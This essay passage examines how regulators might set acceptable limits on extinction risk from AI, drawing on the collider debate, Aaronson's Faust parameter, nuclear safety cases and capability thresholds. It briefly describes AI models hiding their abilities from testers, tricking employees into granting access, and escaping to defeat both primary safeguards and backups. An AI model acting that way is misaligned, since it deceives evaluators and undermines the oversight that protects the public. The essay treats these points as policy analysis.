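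The physicist Adrian Kent criticised this reasoning in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). With six billion people alive, a bound of 1 in 50 million still allows up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious bound from another group allowed 60,000. Kent objected to treating such bounds as good enough by themselves. He did not claim that the collider was that dangerous, since these were upper limits and the theoretical arguments were reassuring. He calculated that, to be consistent with ordinary radiation policy, the yearly risk could be no more than about 1 in 1,000 trillion, even if future generations counted for nothing. Holding expected deaths at the level where ONR's inspectors stop pressing for improvements gives a similar figure, about 1 in 800 trillion.

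Kent wanted scientists to agree on a limit for acceptable risk well before any dangerous experiment, with help from experts who had no stake in it. Otherwise, people who badly want to run the experiment can calculate the risk first and then decide it is small enough.

A very small probability is also only as reliable as the argument behind it, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The true risk is

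(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds one in a million to the total risk, a thousand times the figure in the report. American scientists made such a mistake in 1954, when they expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific to yield about six megatons. It yielded fifteen because they had overlooked a nuclear reaction in the fuel.

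### Aaronson's Faust parameter

The best-known personal limit on AI risk comes from Aaronson's *Should GPT exist?*, which he wrote in February 2023 while working on safety at OpenAI. He defined a person's **Faust parameter** as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

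His main reason was curiosity. He thought a model clever enough to be terrifying would also be clever enough to prove theorems that people can't, and perhaps to discover the quantum theory of gravity. He was already pessimistic about climate change, war and the survival of democracy, and wanted to see whether AI could help. He also distrusted confident campaigns against new technology. He believed the activists who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s had made the world more dependent on fossil fuels while thinking they were saving it.

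Some readers took Aaronson's 2% as his estimate of the danger. He corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but separately gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. If he is right about that, a limit should apply to the overall change in risk. For example, if other dangers had a 5% chance of ending humanity, and AI cut that to 2% while adding a separate 2% of its own, the total would fall to about 4%. A developer who used this argument would need evidence that AI would reduce the other dangers, and Aaronson offered his figures only as rough personal guesses.

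Aaronson may no longer hold his earlier views. Writing later about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he conceded that they had seen further ahead than he had and said that "the least I can do is update".

Like a break-even risk, a Faust parameter measures how much risk one person would accept. The benefit Aaronson had in mind was knowledge, which a physicist may value far more than a farmer with a sick child does. The physicist can sensibly report his own limit, but a regulator can infer almost nothing from it about the farmer's.

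### Small risks add up

Häggström treats the Faust parameter more broadly, as a limit on the extinction risk from AI development. He objects to applying it to one release at a time because the risks accumulate.

If each release carries an independent 2% risk of killing everyone, the chance that at least one of n releases does so is 1 − 0.98<sup>n</sup>. That is 18% for ten releases and 51% for 35. A regulator could find that each of 35 models met the limit and still have approved a series of releases more likely than not to cause extinction. A good safety record would give little warning, because humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving the first ten releases.

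Aaronson's original definition avoids this problem because he would accept a 2% risk once, in return for all the answers. No single release is likely to provide them.

The online essay *On extinction risk over time and AI* goes further, arguing that someone who will risk extinction whenever the reasons seem good enough will keep hearing good reasons, and the risks will add up until extinction is almost certain. Promising to stop later doesn't help, because people can always postpone stopping again. The essay concludes that humanity must refuse all such risks now, unless AI would lower the overall risk of extinction or prevent something even worse.

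That conclusion is too strong, because repeated risks make extinction nearly certain only if they don't shrink fast enough. If the first risk is 1% and each later one is half the one before, the total never exceeds 2%, however many there are. One reader of the essay also suggested that a successful AI project might make the world so secure that nobody would need to gamble again. In that case, one larger risk could be better than a long series of small ones. But every company could say that its next model would end the series.

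### One risk budget for all developers

A government could answer Häggström's objection by limiting the total risk. If the whole industry had a risk budget of 2%, divided equally among 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,700.

In 1988 HSE suggested a similar limit, under which one considerable accident every 10,000 years would be just tolerable for a whole programme of modern reactors. By 1992 it still thought there must be some maximum number of reactors, but said this was difficult or impossible to work out because nobody knew how safe future designs would be and competing companies would propose new stations one at a time. HSE therefore went back to a limit for each plant. It also had no way to include France's reactors in its calculations, although an accident at some of them could affect southern Britain.

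An AI budget would raise all of these problems, beginning with how to divide it. Equal shares for every company would encourage people to set up new companies. Allocating shares in order of application would give developers a reason to hurry. An auction would at least reward a developer that found a safer method, since it would need to buy less risk. But rich companies could buy most of the budget, and developers would probably use the whole 2%. Regulators would still need a separate duty to reduce risk below the limit.

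Governments would have to divide the permitted risk between countries. The United States and China would each want a large share, and neither could easily check how much the other had used. If the present generation used all the permitted risk, later generations would have none left for a project that might be more valuable.

### When nobody agrees on the probability

Suppose a company thinks its new model has a 0.01% chance of killing everyone, while a critic puts the chance at 10%. The model would use one two-hundredth of a 2% risk budget by the company's estimate and five times the budget by the critic's.

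Nuclear engineers have a better starting point because they know how often many reactor parts fail. HSE gives a simplified example in which the main pumps supplying water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years, and the shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. The chance of both failing together is 1 in 10 million a year, provided that nothing causes both failures at once. HSE still warns against taking such figures literally, because no one can be certain that the engineers have thought of everything.

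HSE was much less confident about software. Engineers can't test a complicated program on every possible input, so HSE wouldn't accept a claim that a safety-critical program would fail less than about once in every 10,000 times it was needed. HSE also wanted a simpler, hardwired backup in case the program failed, and nobody has a comparable backup for a superintelligent system that has escaped.

The problem may be worse than unreliable software. ONR doesn't use its numerical risk framework for decisions about sabotage and theft, because an "intelligent adversary" plans its actions, so they don't occur at a steady rate as pump failures do. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would be more like a saboteur than a pump. It could attack the main safeguard and the backup together, in which case multiplying their failure rates would badly understate the danger.

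A regulator could average experts' estimates, but if one expert says 0.01% and another says 99.9%, the average is about 50%, which neither believes. The regulator would ban almost everything if it used the highest estimate instead, and almost nothing if it used the developer's own. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, decline to estimate a probability of extinction. They prefer to study each step that would have to go wrong, because evidence that one step is possible doesn't show that the others are.

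### Limiting what a system can do

The official who must approve the factory's gas tank can limit its size even if she has no idea how likely it is to explode. In ONR's terms, the gas is a hazard, something that could cause harm, and the risk is the chance that it will. ONR allows inspectors to concentrate on the hazard when it is large or when they know too little about the risk.

AI companies use capability thresholds in much the same way. As Häggström describes, the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act independently. A model's overall rating was the highest it received in any area.

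Capability thresholds are easier to use than a 2% limit on extinction risk, because people who disagree widely about that risk may still agree on whether a model can break into a computer network. But somebody must decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and in doing so they implicitly judge the risk. Taking the highest of four capability ratings can also miss dangerous combinations. A model with only moderate skill at both hacking and persuasion might trick an employee into giving it access it couldn't have gained by hacking alone.

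Häggström also doubts that the tests are reliable. Testers can try only a tiny part of what users will do, and people kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A model may also hide its abilities, so the results are trustworthy only if it cannot or will not deceive the testers, which is part of what they are trying to find out.

The danger also depends on how well people can control the system. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them. They admit that there is no agreed way to measure either side of the gap, so it can't be used to set a universal safety threshold. The gap may grow without causing harm if safeguards were more than adequate to begin with, and it may already be too wide even if it stays the same.

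Capability thresholds are most useful for deciding when a project needs closer examination. A regulator has a definite reason to stop the work and ask questions when a model reaches a threshold, though a model below it may still be dangerous.

### Who has to prove that a project is safe?

A British nuclear operator's licence requires it to answer those questions with a **safety case**, which ONR defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an installation is safe. The operator has to admit what it doesn't know and allow for it with cautious assumptions. If the case is inadequate, ONR can withhold permission even if nobody has shown that the plant is dangerous.

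Häggström wants AI developers to bear the same burden of proof. In 2023, Aaronson leaned toward the opposite view, noting that ChatGPT had a hundred million users and, as far as he knew, had killed nobody. He suggested that curiosity should outweigh fear until the harm reached 0.001% of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. This approach is reasonable for dangers that start small and grow, but it gives no protection against a system whose first serious harm is to kill everyone.

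OpenAI called for national regulation in September 2026. Such regulation could require a company to have an approved safety case before it continued training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Requiring approval only before release would be too late for some dangers, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

For the worst nuclear accidents, ONR expects operators to show that the accident is either physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely. CERN aimed for something close to the first standard with its argument from cosmic rays. The developer of a fairly weak model might meet the second by showing that the model lacks the skills needed for a takeover. No one yet knows how to make either argument for a superintelligent system.

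Until somebody can show whether the risk is below the limit, the burden of proof will decide most cases. Requiring developers to prove safety would in effect ban superintelligence until the science improves, whereas requiring critics to prove danger would in effect allow it. People exposed to the risk without their consent have a good claim to the first rule, although Ana could object that it might delay a cure she needs.

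A company might add that a less careful rival will build the system if it doesn't. When ONR judges whether an operator has done its duty, it considers only what that operator controls. But ONR may take account of dangers elsewhere when it makes its own final decision, for example if delaying work at one site would increase the risk at another. An AI regulator could likewise weigh the danger from rivals without letting any company use that danger to excuse a weak safety case.

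### Who may set the limit?

HSE concluded that Parliament and the public should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. It did not think its expertise entitled it to decide how much danger the public should bear. It published its reasoning, invited comments and printed the replies. After another public inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, it adopted the inspector's stricter figure of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations. When HSE later extended its approach to other industries, it received more than 150 responses to its proposals, according to its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. Few of the people at risk can have taken part, but their parliament could overrule the regulator.

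Aaronson says that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, cars or the internet. That is largely true, but legislatures could see the effects of cars before regulating them, while a numerical limit on extinction risk has to be right before anyone has seen the harm.

Compton's supposed limit was more than 6,000 times stricter than Aaronson's 2%, yet he had no more authority than Aaronson to set a limit for everyone. That lack of authority hardly matters when the risk is negligible, as it is when someone makes toast, but it matters a great deal for a limit such as 1 in 10,000. Ben could ask why the figure isn't 1 in a million, and Ana why it isn't 1 in 100. A regulator could tell them how many deaths to expect at each level, but choosing a level for eight billion people would require a public authority that does not yet exist.
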